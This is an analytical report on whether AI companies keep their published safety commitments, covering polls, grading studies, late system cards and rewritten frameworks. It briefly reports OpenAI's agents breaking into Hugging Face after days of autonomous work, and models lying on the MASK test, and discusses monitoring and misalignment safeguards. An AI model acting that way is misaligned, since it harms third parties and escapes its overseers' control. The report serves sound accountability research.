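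Most people already wanted outside checks in 2025, when 72% told Gallup that independent experts should test AI systems for safety and only 16% thought each company should be allowed to write its own rules. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) found that in June 2026, 89% supported independent review of the most powerful systems before release, and the same share wanted companies to publish their safety test results. The questions were worded too differently to treat 72% and 89% as a trend. Asked about regulations that the industry drafts, 43% said they were mainly for the companies' benefit and 9% mainly to protect the public.

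### What employees have done

Employees know more than the public, and their actions are often more informative than a poll. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 people working at AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors.

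The letter is good evidence that concern inside the companies extends well beyond a few people who resign, but weaker evidence that the signatories distrust their employers' safety claims. They asked the government for international action, which suggests they thought no company could be relied on to slow down alone. That could be true even of an entirely candid company if its competitors were ruthless. Signing was also a smaller sacrifice than resigning and giving up shares, as Coxon did. The people who didn't sign may have disagreed, worried about their careers or been busy.

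By contrast, most of OpenAI's staff sided with Altman against the board in November 2023. They had not seen the board's evidence, and many had a lot to lose if the company collapsed. Employees' confidence is better evidence about the state of the models than about their leaders' honesty, because an engineer may know exactly how a model behaved in a test last week but have no idea what the chief executive told the directors about it.

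### What investors have done

The accusations have not obviously driven investors away. In May 2026, two and a half years after OpenAI's board made its accusation public, Sutskever's stake in the company was still worth billions. OpenAI later delayed its share offering, but a company can do that for many reasons unrelated to trust, and Anthropic went ahead with its own offering.

Investors could believe an accusation and still keep their shares, because most of the harm from an AI disaster would fall on other people. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion, and an accusation convinces everyone that there is an extra 1% chance of an accident that would bankrupt it and do $2 trillion of damage to others. The shareholders' expected loss is $1 billion, or 1% of the company's value, so the share price would barely move. A regulator ought to be alarmed, because the expected loss to everyone else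 is $20 billion.

Investors should worry more about concealment if it makes them doubt other claims they take on trust. A chief executive who misleads directors about a safety review might also mislead them about revenue. But if a reputation for caution works as a "moat", as the analyst Harrison Rolfes argued, investors may pay for the appearance of safety even when no one has verified the company's claims.

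### Why customers use products from companies they distrust

AI use has grown alongside distrust. Quinnipiac found that the share of Americans who had used AI tools to research a topic rose from 37% in April 2025 to 51% in March 2026, while the share who had never used AI tools fell from 33% to 27%. In the Morning Consult data, chatbot use rose from 31% in May 2024 to 49% in April 2026 and kept rising after trust peaked. In Britain, YouGov found that 60% of adults had little or no trust in AI even as more people began using it.

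The Annenberg survey is an exception. The share of people who had used AI almost every day in the past month fell from 22% in the spring to 16% in June and July, and the share who had not used it at all rose from 16% to 21%. The fall in daily use is too large to be explained by chance alone. It was steepest among people under 30, so the summer break from studying may explain some of it, though daily use fell in every age group. None of these figures covers the months since September, so they cannot show whether customers left after the latest accusations.

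Differences between users and non-users explain some of the apparent contradiction. In the summer round of the Annenberg survey, 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to harm the country, compared with 29% of heavy users. But many people who have used AI must also distrust the leaders of the companies. If about 73% of Americans have used AI and 74% have little or no trust in those leaders, at least 47% belong to both groups.

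Many Americans trust AI for some tasks but not others. In a spring survey of 1,099 US adult citizens, YouGov (2026) found that 47% trusted AI a fair amount or a great deal to provide accurate information, but only 23% trusted it to make ethical decisions.

A tool can also be worth using even if it is often wrong. Suppose a chatbot answers a question in one minute, checking the answer takes five, and finding it without AI takes 20. If the chatbot is wrong 30% of the time and the user then has to start again, the average is 1 + 5 + (0.3 × 20) = 12 minutes, which still saves eight. The user doesn't have to trust the company, because they can check the answer. They have no similarly quick way to check a company's claim that an unreleased model is safe, so good experiences with the product give them little reason to believe that claim.

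Customers can switch to a more trusted company, but few seem to choose on that basis. YouGov's *ChatGPT leads U.S. AI brand rankings, while Gemini shows momentum* (2026), published in August, found that among Americans who had used generative AI in the previous 30 days, 33.7% preferred ChatGPT, 18.2% preferred Gemini and 6.1% preferred Anthropic's Claude. Claude was not the favourite despite Anthropic's high place in the reputation rankings. Some people may also have no choice because their employer has picked the tool.

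Customers who gave up AI altogether would be little safer. They would keep their private files away from a company they distrust, but they would be as exposed as everyone else if a model escaped its developer's control or helped somebody build a weapon.

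## How far published commitments have been carried out

A record of kept or broken promises is better evidence than polls of whether AI companies deserve trust. Four studies have graded the companies' commitments or conduct, but only one was designed to check whether they had kept their promises. The other three graded the wording of promises, general safety practice and openness, so a low grade in those studies doesn't necessarily mean that a company broke a promise.

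### Turning a promise into a score

The 2023 White House commitments are three pages long and do not specify what a company must do to satisfy them. To make them testable, Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each a phrase from the original text. A company earned a point if its own published documents showed that it had done what the phrase described.

The promise to protect model weights, for example, became three indicators:

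| Phrase in the commitment | Companies that earned the point, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Keep the weights "in an appropriately secure environment" | 5 |
| Establish "a robust insider threat detection program" | 2 |
| Limit access "to those whose job function requires it" | 4 |

The researchers scored 16 companies on 30 indicators, making 480 decisions in all. Two of them made each decision separately, and the whole team settled disagreements. The two initially agreed on 75.6% of the decisions, while two people awarding points at random, at the same overall rate, would have agreed on about half. The scores are therefore far from arbitrary, but about a quarter of the decisions were open to dispute.

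The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple, which signed up a year after the first companies, came last with 13%. Each indicator is worth 3.3 percentage points, so OpenAI's lead over Anthropic is equivalent to one indicator.

Companies scored lowest on model weights. The study's abstract gives an average of 17%, with 11 companies at zero. Its detailed scores, which the table above uses, give an average of 23%, with ten companies at zero. The difference is entirely due to Palantir, which has all three points in the detailed scores and apparently none in the abstract's figures.

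A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company could therefore protect its model weights well, publish nothing about it, and score zero without breaking a commitment.

A point does not prove that a company kept its promise either. Meta earned a point on child protection for working with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Eight companies received the watermarking point automatically because they do not make models that produce audio or images. Without those automatic points, the average score would fall from 53% to about 50%.

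A zero for public reporting comes closer to a broken promise than a zero for any other commitment. All 16 companies had described what their models could do, which also helps market them, but only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) had published safety evaluations that satisfied the researchers. Some of the other 11 may not have been obliged to publish any, because the first seven signatories made promises only about models more powerful than the best then available, and the later ones only about models more powerful than their own best.

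Companies can judge their own compliance more generously than the researchers did. Meta thought that publishing material about its models met the commitment to share information with governments and other companies. The researchers disagreed because they counted only information that went beyond what was already public. They praised Anthropic for a web page that lists what it has done on each of its commitments, though the page shows only how Anthropic judges its own compliance.

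The study's evidence ends on 31 December 2024, before the disputes over system cards described below and the incidents of 2026. The study also does not measure what the companies were doing before they signed, so it cannot show whether the commitments changed their behaviour.

### What the safety frameworks promise

A company can easily keep its commitments if it promises very little. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined how much 12 companies had promised. The researchers, from the nonprofit SaferAI, graded each company's framework from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Firm wording scored higher than wording that left the company a choice, such as "we may consider".

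Anthropic's framework scored 34%, OpenAI's 33%, Google DeepMind's 20%, xAI's 16% and Cohere's 8%. The median was 18%. The scores are very low partly because the standard comes from industries with decades of practice. But a company that adopted the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so most companies could promise much more without devising new provisions.

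The frameworks were especially weak on stating how much risk a company would accept, where every company scored below 25%. Most scored near zero on looking for kinds of danger not yet identified, and seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit.

These scores don't measure conduct. A company could score well and ignore its framework, or score badly and be very careful in practice. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that xAI released Grok 4 without a system card after committing to share its evaluation results.

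The study helps explain why it is hard to tell whether companies keep their promises. Suppose one company writes in its framework that it "will pause" if a model passes a certain test, and another writes that it "may consider pausing" if the risk becomes severe. If both carry on regardless, the first has broken its promise, but the second can reply that it considered pausing or that the risk was not severe. Most of the frameworks use the second kind of wording for major decisions such as halting development.

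SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, which came third with 24%. The researchers disclosed this and published their reasons for every score, so readers can check whether they were too generous. They graded the version of Anthropic's policy in force in May 2025, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026.

### Grades for safety practice

The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index covers companies' conduct as well as their promises. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. The institute organised the evidence under 37 indicators in six areas, ranging from risk assessment to whistleblower protection.

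| Company | Average (A+ = 4.3) | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− |
| xAI | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F |

One passage in the index lists OpenAI's grade as a C+, but the company's score of 2.28 is just below the 2.3 required for that grade. Companies did worst on plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, where none got above a D+.

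The experts decided for themselves how much each indicator mattered, and the institute published only their average grades. Readers therefore cannot tell whether a C means that the experts broadly agreed or that some gave a B and others a D.

The evidence also depends heavily on what the companies say about themselves. The institute says it has to assume that their official reports are truthful, which is a large assumption in a study of whether companies can be trusted. For instance, it lists Anthropic's framework as "substantially implemented" based on Anthropic's own answer to a survey. Only five of the nine companies answered that survey.

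The institute's finding that "Safety rhetoric outpaces revealed behavior" rests mostly on political examples. OpenAI has called for global institutions that could slow AI development, but it opposed SB 53, a California safety bill. The reviewers also pointed to its connection with Leading the Future, a political fundraising group. They contrasted the public warnings of Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, with Google's "largely uncooperative" approach to policy. Elon Musk supported an earlier California safety bill, but his company xAI said little about most policy questions.

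These contrasts are a reason to give less weight to what the leaders say, but they are not broken commitments. An executive can sincerely want AI to develop more slowly and still think a particular bill is badly written. Hassabis may also have limited influence over how Google lobbies.

The institute's own campaigning may have influenced the index. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. Among the nine companies, only Z.ai's chief executive had signed. A company that had kept every promise could still look worse for not supporting a ban. The panel also includes Sneha Revanur, whose organisation Encode campaigns for AI regulation. One indicator and one reviewer cannot account for an F, but they could shift a company by one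 grade.

Wang and colleagues, Stelling and colleagues, and the institute's panel all put Anthropic and OpenAI in the top two places. This agreement is somewhat less significant than it looks, because the institute took its safety framework indicators, and some of the underlying evidence, from SaferAI.

### Openness about models

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) also found that companies disclose less than they did in 2024. The index scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about how they built their main model, what it can do and how people use it. The average for 13 companies was about 41, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14.

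Mistral's score fell by 37 points, Meta's by 29, OpenAI's by 14, Google's by 6 and Anthropic's by 5. These drops are hard to interpret because the researchers changed many of the indicators in 2025. They also added companies that had never taken part, including xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba, which affects the average.

The way the researchers collected the evidence changed too. In 2024 every company filed its own report, and much of that year's improvement came from facts that companies first made public in those reports. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) shows that only seven companies filed reports in 2025, so the researchers had to compile the evidence for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI. Some of the fall may therefore come from the different test and from companies putting in less effort, but some of it is a real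 loss of information. In 2024 AI21 Labs, one of the highest scorers, published how much computing power and energy it had used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

The index is only partly about safety, so a company can score well by being very open about its training data without having published much about dangerous uses of its model. IBM scored just 53% in the White House study, with no points for testing its models by attacking them.

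The findings on evaluations matter most for safety claims. Companies usually published some test results, but often with too little detail for others to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how much the test questions overlapped with the model's training data. Such overlap can make a model look more capable or safer than it is, because the model may have learned the expected answers.

Wan and colleagues scored five members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI), and all five ranked in the middle. The researchers suggest that these companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain little from being exceptionally open. The five companies also disclosed similar information. For example, Anthropic disclosed everything that OpenAI did, with two exceptions, as well as some information that OpenAI did not.

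### Which companies published the frameworks they promised at Seoul

Anyone can check whether the companies that signed the Seoul commitments of May 2024 have published the safety frameworks they promised. According to METR, 12 of the 20 signatories had done so by December 2025.

Stelling and colleagues name six signatories that had not published a framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI (now called Z.ai). The other two signatories, IBM and Samsung, appear on neither list, so it is unclear whether they had published one. In June 2026, more than two years after the summit, the Future of Life Institute still found no published framework from Mistral or Z.ai.

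Mistral has also signed the European Union's code of practice, under which developers of the riskiest models give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. It may therefore have written a framework that the public cannot see. That could satisfy a regulator, but it would not fulfil Mistral's promise at Seoul to publish one.

DeepSeek and Alibaba have no published frameworks either, but they did not sign the Seoul commitments. On this point they have been less careful than Google or OpenAI, but no less honest than Mistral. The safety grades alone do not distinguish carefulness from honesty.

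xAI did publish a framework, but late. It released a draft in February 2025 and gave itself until 10 May to finish it. Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported that the deadline had passed without a final version, citing the Midas Project, an AI watchdog. The final framework from xAI (2025) is dated 20 August, 102 days after the deadline.

The final version was also weaker in one respect. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI removed the specific capability thresholds set in the draft. Grok 4, released in July, had exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattack skills.

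xAI kept its promise to publish a safety framework, but one of the framework's thresholds was so lenient that it would rarely stop a release. Under the August framework, xAI could release a model if it was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* adds that MASK has almost nothing to do with the kind of misalignment that could cause a catastrophe.

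### Late and missing system cards

System cards have caused more disputes than frameworks, because a company is supposed to publish a new one with each major model and the promises are unclear about which models count. The Seoul signatories agreed to be open about their models' capabilities and the results of their risk assessments.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and called it the company's most capable model yet. Anyone could use it for free, but Google published nothing about safety testing. On 3 April, Google's head of product for Gemini said the company had not published a system card because the release was "experimental", according to a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI. Google then told Fortune (2025) that it had tested the model and that the card was "forthcoming".

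The six-page card appeared some weeks after the release. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, called it "meager". Google told Fortune it was "inaccurate" to suggest that the company had gone back on its commitments. A longer report followed in late June.

In July a member of the UK Parliament asked whether Google had complied with the Seoul commitments. Feryal Clark, a technology minister, answered that the government expected all signatories "to stand by their agreements" (Parallel Parliament, *Google*, 2025). In August, 60 British lawmakers signed a letter that called the delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public" (Fortune, 2025). Google DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made at Seoul.

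The dispute depends largely on whether an "experimental" release counts as a release. The lawmakers asked Google to define deployment clearly. Their complaint seems right to me on the substance, because a model that anyone can use can do the same harm whatever its label. If the label were enough to postpone a safety report, a company could delay every report until the public had used the model for months.

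Google's defence also left out when the UK government's AI Security Institute received Gemini 2.5. Its spokesperson said that Google's models undergo checks by outside testers, including the institute, "and Gemini 2.5 is no exception". But Google also told TIME that it had shared the model with the institute only after the March release. The spokesperson's statement was accurate, but many readers would have assumed that the institute had seen the model before the public did.

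OpenAI also published the system card for Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, weeks after the tool came out. It then decided not to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, arguing that the model was "not a frontier model" because OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models did better on many benchmarks, according to Fortune.

The White House commitments that OpenAI signed in July 2023 cover only models more powerful than the "current industry frontier". If "current" means at the time of a model's release, OpenAI's argument fits the wording. If it means July 2023, the commitments probably covered GPT-4.1. On either reading, the argument is less convincing as a safety policy, because a weaker model with many users can still do harm, and outsiders need some evidence to confirm that it is weaker in the ways that matter. Meta did publish a card for Llama 4, which it presented as a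 frontier model, but the card was about as short and vague as Google's first one.

xAI gave no explanation. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card, as it had done with earlier models, and did not answer questions from Fortune (2025) about whether a card existed. xAI never signed the White House commitments, but it did sign at Seoul. Its first card came out in August, along with its framework. The 2025 Transparency Index graded an older model, Grok 3, and Stanford HAI reported that xAI had shared no information about its models' risks or what it did to reduce them.

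xAI's record has improved since then. On 30 December 2025, days before SB 53 took effect, xAI (2025) updated its framework and stated that it complied with the new law. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), published in April, covers malicious use and loss of control, and includes tests related to weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. xAI (2026) issued another version of the framework in June.

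The law may have helped, since the December framework cites it, but it can't be the only reason, because xAI published its first card before the governor signed the bill. The content is still thin in places. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers complained of "gaping holes" in xAI's risk assessment, including missing data on whether its models could automate AI research.

### Sorting the promises

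The table below counts a promise as kept if the company published what it said it would, as partly kept if the document was late or lacked detail, and as broken if the document was missing when it was due. Some promises can't be judged because the wording is too vague or the evidence is private. The table leaves out promises that companies later rewrote.

| Verdict | Promise | Companies | Evidence |
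|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Publish a safety framework (Seoul) | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI | All published by December 2025, though many are vague |
| Kept | Report what models can do (White House) | All 16 signatories | Public documents up to the end of 2024 |
| Partly kept | Publish a safety framework (Seoul) | xAI | Final version 102 days after its own deadline |
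| Partly kept | Be open about risk assessments (Seoul) | Google, for Gemini 2.5 Pro | Six-page card weeks after release, longer report in June 2025 |
| Partly kept | Be open about risk assessments (Seoul) | Meta, for Llama 4 | A card with little detail |
| Broken | Publish a safety framework (Seoul) | Mistral, Z.ai | Nothing public by June 2026 |
| Broken | Publish a safety framework (Seoul) | 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Technology Innovation Institute | Nothing public when SaferAI checked |
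| Broken | Be open about risk assessments (Seoul) | xAI, for Grok 4 | No card at release in July 2025 |
| Impossible to tell | Publish a safety framework (Seoul) | IBM, Samsung | On neither list |
| Impossible to tell | Be open about risk assessments (Seoul) | OpenAI, for GPT-4.1 | No report; OpenAI says it was not a frontier model |
| Impossible to tell | Protect model weights (White House) | 10 or 11 of the 16 signatories | No public evidence, and no duty to publish any |
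| Impossible to tell | Empower trust and safety teams (White House) | All signatories except Google and Inflection AI | Vague wording and no adequate public evidence |

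## Commitments that were rewritten or disputed when they began to bind

A company can technically keep a safety commitment by rewriting it or interpreting it narrowly. Frontier developers have done both, often just as a model was approaching the capability that the commitment covered.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required stricter sets of safeguards, called AI Safety Levels, for more capable models. The company promised to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its models became too capable for its safeguards, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. In October 2024 Anthropic restated this as a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". The company later described the promise as applying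 whether or not other developers took similar care.

Anthropic dropped that promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. It now separates the safeguards it plans to adopt regardless of what competitors do from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. It still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model. Its working test for "highly capable" is whether the model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

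In the first situation, Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and it would wait until it had a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained or until it no longer had a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that kind of argument, and it would wait until its own protections were at least as good as theirs.

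Neither situation is a close race against careless competitors, so the new promise, unlike the old one, does not cover the case in which pausing would hurt Anthropic most. Anthropic can go ahead largely because others are taking similar risks, provided its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust explicitly approve the risk report.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. First, its thresholds had turned out to be much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Second, governments had moved slowly on safety. Third, one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. Anthropic said that defining the higher levels so that they were easy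 to meet would have undermined the policy's purpose.

A fourth reason came from Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy. In the Midas Project article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher quotes him as saying that the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He does not believe Anthropic made unreasonable judgments under that pressure, but the pressure is still a serious argument for the rewrite. If crossing a threshold would ruin the company, the people who interpret the tests have a strong motive to find that the model has not crossed it. Outsiders may learn more from a company that admits a danger and continues than from one that promises to pause but never finds that it needs to.

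Critics focused on the competitive motive. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. But Anthropic already had competitors in 2023, and the promise was valuable because it was supposed to hold despite competition. Zvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments. Researchers Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted in July 2024 that companies would easily discard such policies "once they become inconvenient".

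Anthropic made the change before it had to pause, and described it openly. An earlier revision came much closer to when a rule took effect. On 14 May 2025, the company narrowed its security standard for the third safety level so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal a model. Eight days later, it activated that level for the first time.

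Version 3.0 also helped outsiders by introducing the risk reports, in one of which Anthropic disclosed the eleven-month gap in its bioweapon filters. But outsiders cannot count on the current text staying the same for long. The change log in Anthropic's July version lists four further revisions between 2 April and 8 July 2026.

### Similar changes at other companies

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, allowed the company to keep developing a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was "high" or lower. Since April 2025, OpenAI has promised to halt development of a model with Critical abilities only until it has "specified" adequate safeguards. It can do that by writing the safeguards down, which is much easier than showing that they work.

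*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that the 2025 version also stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI's reason was that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, which starts at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. That is reasonable given that definition, but OpenAI chose the definition. OpenAI also made AI self-improvement a separate risk category, so the revision did not only weaken the framework.

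Google DeepMind and Meta have made some of their promises depend on their competitors. In the February 2025 version of its framework, Google DeepMind warned that its adoption of the safeguards may depend on whether other companies adopt similar ones. Under Meta's framework from the same month, a model reaches a threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If a competitor had already released an equally dangerous model, Meta could argue that its own was below the threshold.

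Companies can also keep a commitment's wording but interpret it in their own favor. Google's framework requires new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode for its Gemini models. The updated mode scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. According to Gallagher, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later said that Google had also done additional safety evaluations. A week after the update Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own system card, and the Midas Project suspects that Deep Think had already been using the new model. That is an inference, but the increase in the score seems material whichever model was responsible.

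xAI took only a week to find an exception to its rule against releasing models that lie more than half the time on the MASK test. Its coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, lied 71.9% of the time. xAI said the threshold did not apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher replies that losing control is arguably a greater danger with a model that carries out tasks on its own.

### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

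In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how to control AI much smarter than people, and pledged to give it, over the next four years, 20% of the computing power the company had "secured to date". Less than a year later OpenAI dissolved the team, after both its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported in May 2024, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power.

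The pledge was smaller than it sounded, because "to date" fixed the total at its 2023 level. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing capacity then and 1,000 units later. A team that could always use 20 units would have 2% of the later capacity. If the 20 units had to last four years, the team would have five a year, or 0.5%. Outsiders would have needed the 2023 total, the counting method and the team's actual use to check the promise, and OpenAI's announcement gave none of them. If Fortune's sources are right, OpenAI fell short despite the pledge's loose wording.

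### Three words in the Preparedness Framework

In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity, the level below Critical. OpenAI's framework requires protections against misuse and theft for models rated High in this category. It also requires safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment", in case a model with hacking skills acts against the company from inside.

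The Midas Project accused OpenAI of using the model without those misalignment safeguards and thereby breaking SB 53, which requires companies to follow their published frameworks. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI was "confident in our compliance".

OpenAI's defence depended on the phrase "in conjunction with". The framework sets out each threshold in a table, with the risk in one column and the required safeguards in another. The risk column describes a model that could bypass OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction. The safeguards column does not mention autonomy.

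OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-5.3-Codex* system card that it had "recently realized" its wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the safeguards only for models with both High cyber ability and long-range autonomy, and it did not believe GPT-5.3-Codex had that autonomy. Its spokesperson said that indirect tests and internal experts' judgment supported this.

OpenAI's reading makes some sense as policy, because the framework describes the safeguards as "risk-specific" and a model that cannot act alone for long is unlikely to sabotage a company. But OpenAI could have accepted the requirement and tried to meet it by making that argument in a safeguards report, its internal case that the protections are adequate. The framework allows such a report to claim that a model lacks autonomous ability.

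Critics read the commitment as requiring OpenAI to show that the model was safe to use widely inside the company. That would have been difficult, because OpenAI admitted that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and that its internal monitoring, which checked activity only afterwards, was not adequate for a safeguards report on internal risks. On OpenAI's own reading, it could skip that step because weak tests had not shown the model to be autonomous.

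The evidence about the model's autonomy was mixed:

- In OpenAI's simulated network attacks, GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 80% of scenarios, compared with 53% for its predecessor. The company wrote that the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy".
- The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw it make progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours of work.
- The security company Irregular gave it a set of attacks that required planning over several stages, and it solved none of them.

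The last result is the best support for OpenAI, since its definition requires enough autonomy to carry out a severe attack.

On the wording alone, the critics have the better case. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me". Zvi and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler agreed. Before the dispute, an online commentary called *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had described cybersecurity as the only category "that triggers safeguards against misalignment". OpenAI may still be telling the truth about what it meant, because people sometimes draft rules badly. But it explained this meaning only in the system card for the first model to trigger the rule, when the explanation was most convenient.

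No regulator has publicly settled the question. The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. OpenAI promised to clarify its meaning in future versions of the framework, but in September 2026 Not For Private Gain reported that the company had not updated it since April 2025.

The dispute returned in July, after OpenAI's agents, which had reportedly worked on their own for days, broke into Hugging Face. Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* that Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project asked "where are the safeguards now". OpenAI later said it believed, based on retrospective tests, that the protections on its public products would have prevented the break-in. If so, OpenAI had suitable safeguards but was not using them in the internal tests that needed them. The disputed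 rule might not have changed this, because OpenAI could have argued that a test was not a "large-scale internal deployment".

By 18 August OpenAI required monitoring of all reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) and all evaluations that involved tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), staff must pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers. An added cost of that size gives a company good reason to prefer a narrower reading of the rule.

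### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, which it wrote to meet its legal duties, differs from the voluntary Preparedness Framework on several points. OpenAI can face penalties under SB 53 if it violates the Governance Framework.

| | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Highest level of cyber ability | Halt development until OpenAI has specified safeguards | Almost identical definition, but no rule to halt development |
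| Models used only inside OpenAI | Includes significant new agents | Includes them only "in some cases" |
| Misalignment safeguards for internal use | Required at High cyber ability, subject to the disputed condition | No specific requirement |
| Outside testing | OpenAI will arrange it if it judges it warranted and feasible | OpenAI "may" seek outside input |
| AI self-improvement | Separate category, with a rule to halt development | Part of "loss of control", with no such rule |
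| Manipulation of the public | Not a tracked risk | Included, though the approach is "exploratory" |
| Smallest disaster covered | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage |

The legal framework is broader in some ways. It covers smaller disasters, includes a process for reporting incidents to the authorities, and bars OpenAI from deploying a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, though OpenAI decides what is acceptable. Not For Private Gain, however, calls the framework "watered-down", which is fair when applied to the most demanding promises. The framework has no equivalent of the rule at the centre of the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. This omission doesn't prove that OpenAI wrote the framework in response to the dispute, since the company also had to satisfy European rules.

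SB 53 gives companies a reason to promise less, because it requires them to follow their frameworks but lets them decide most of what the frameworks contain. A company that writes "we will halt" risks breaking the law if it carries on, and it gets no legal reward for making the stronger promise. A careful lawyer would therefore recommend wording such as "we may seek advice", which the company can hardly violate.

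The fines are too small to explain this by themselves. Gallagher puts the maximum at $1 million per violation and OpenAI's valuation at $730 billion. A finding that a company had broken a safety law could do it much more damage than a fine, because customers, investors and opposing lawyers would all use the finding against it.

Anthropic had similarly published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for legal purposes just before SB 53 took effect, although it had supported the bill. It kept its more detailed promises in its voluntary policy. Gallagher says the legal version defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them.

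The companies can reasonably reply that a single document would be worse, because they might delete their ambitious promises if each one carried a legal risk. A voluntary policy lets them aim higher than the law requires. OpenAI still calls the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach. But this arrangement also makes the promises outsiders care about most, such as halting development, the hardest to enforce.

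### Astra reaches a level with no written safeguards

When OpenAI revised the Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it had no models with Critical abilities and had not written safeguards for such models. It expected to update the framework "before reaching such a level with any model", but it did not do so before Astra reached that level.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra might be Critical. It said it was introducing stricter controls, such as isolated test environments and stronger protection for the model's weights, and pausing only the work on Astra that did not yet meet them. On 28 August it restarted its largest reinforcement learning run. Four days later it confirmed the Critical rating and, in the same announcement, judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release.

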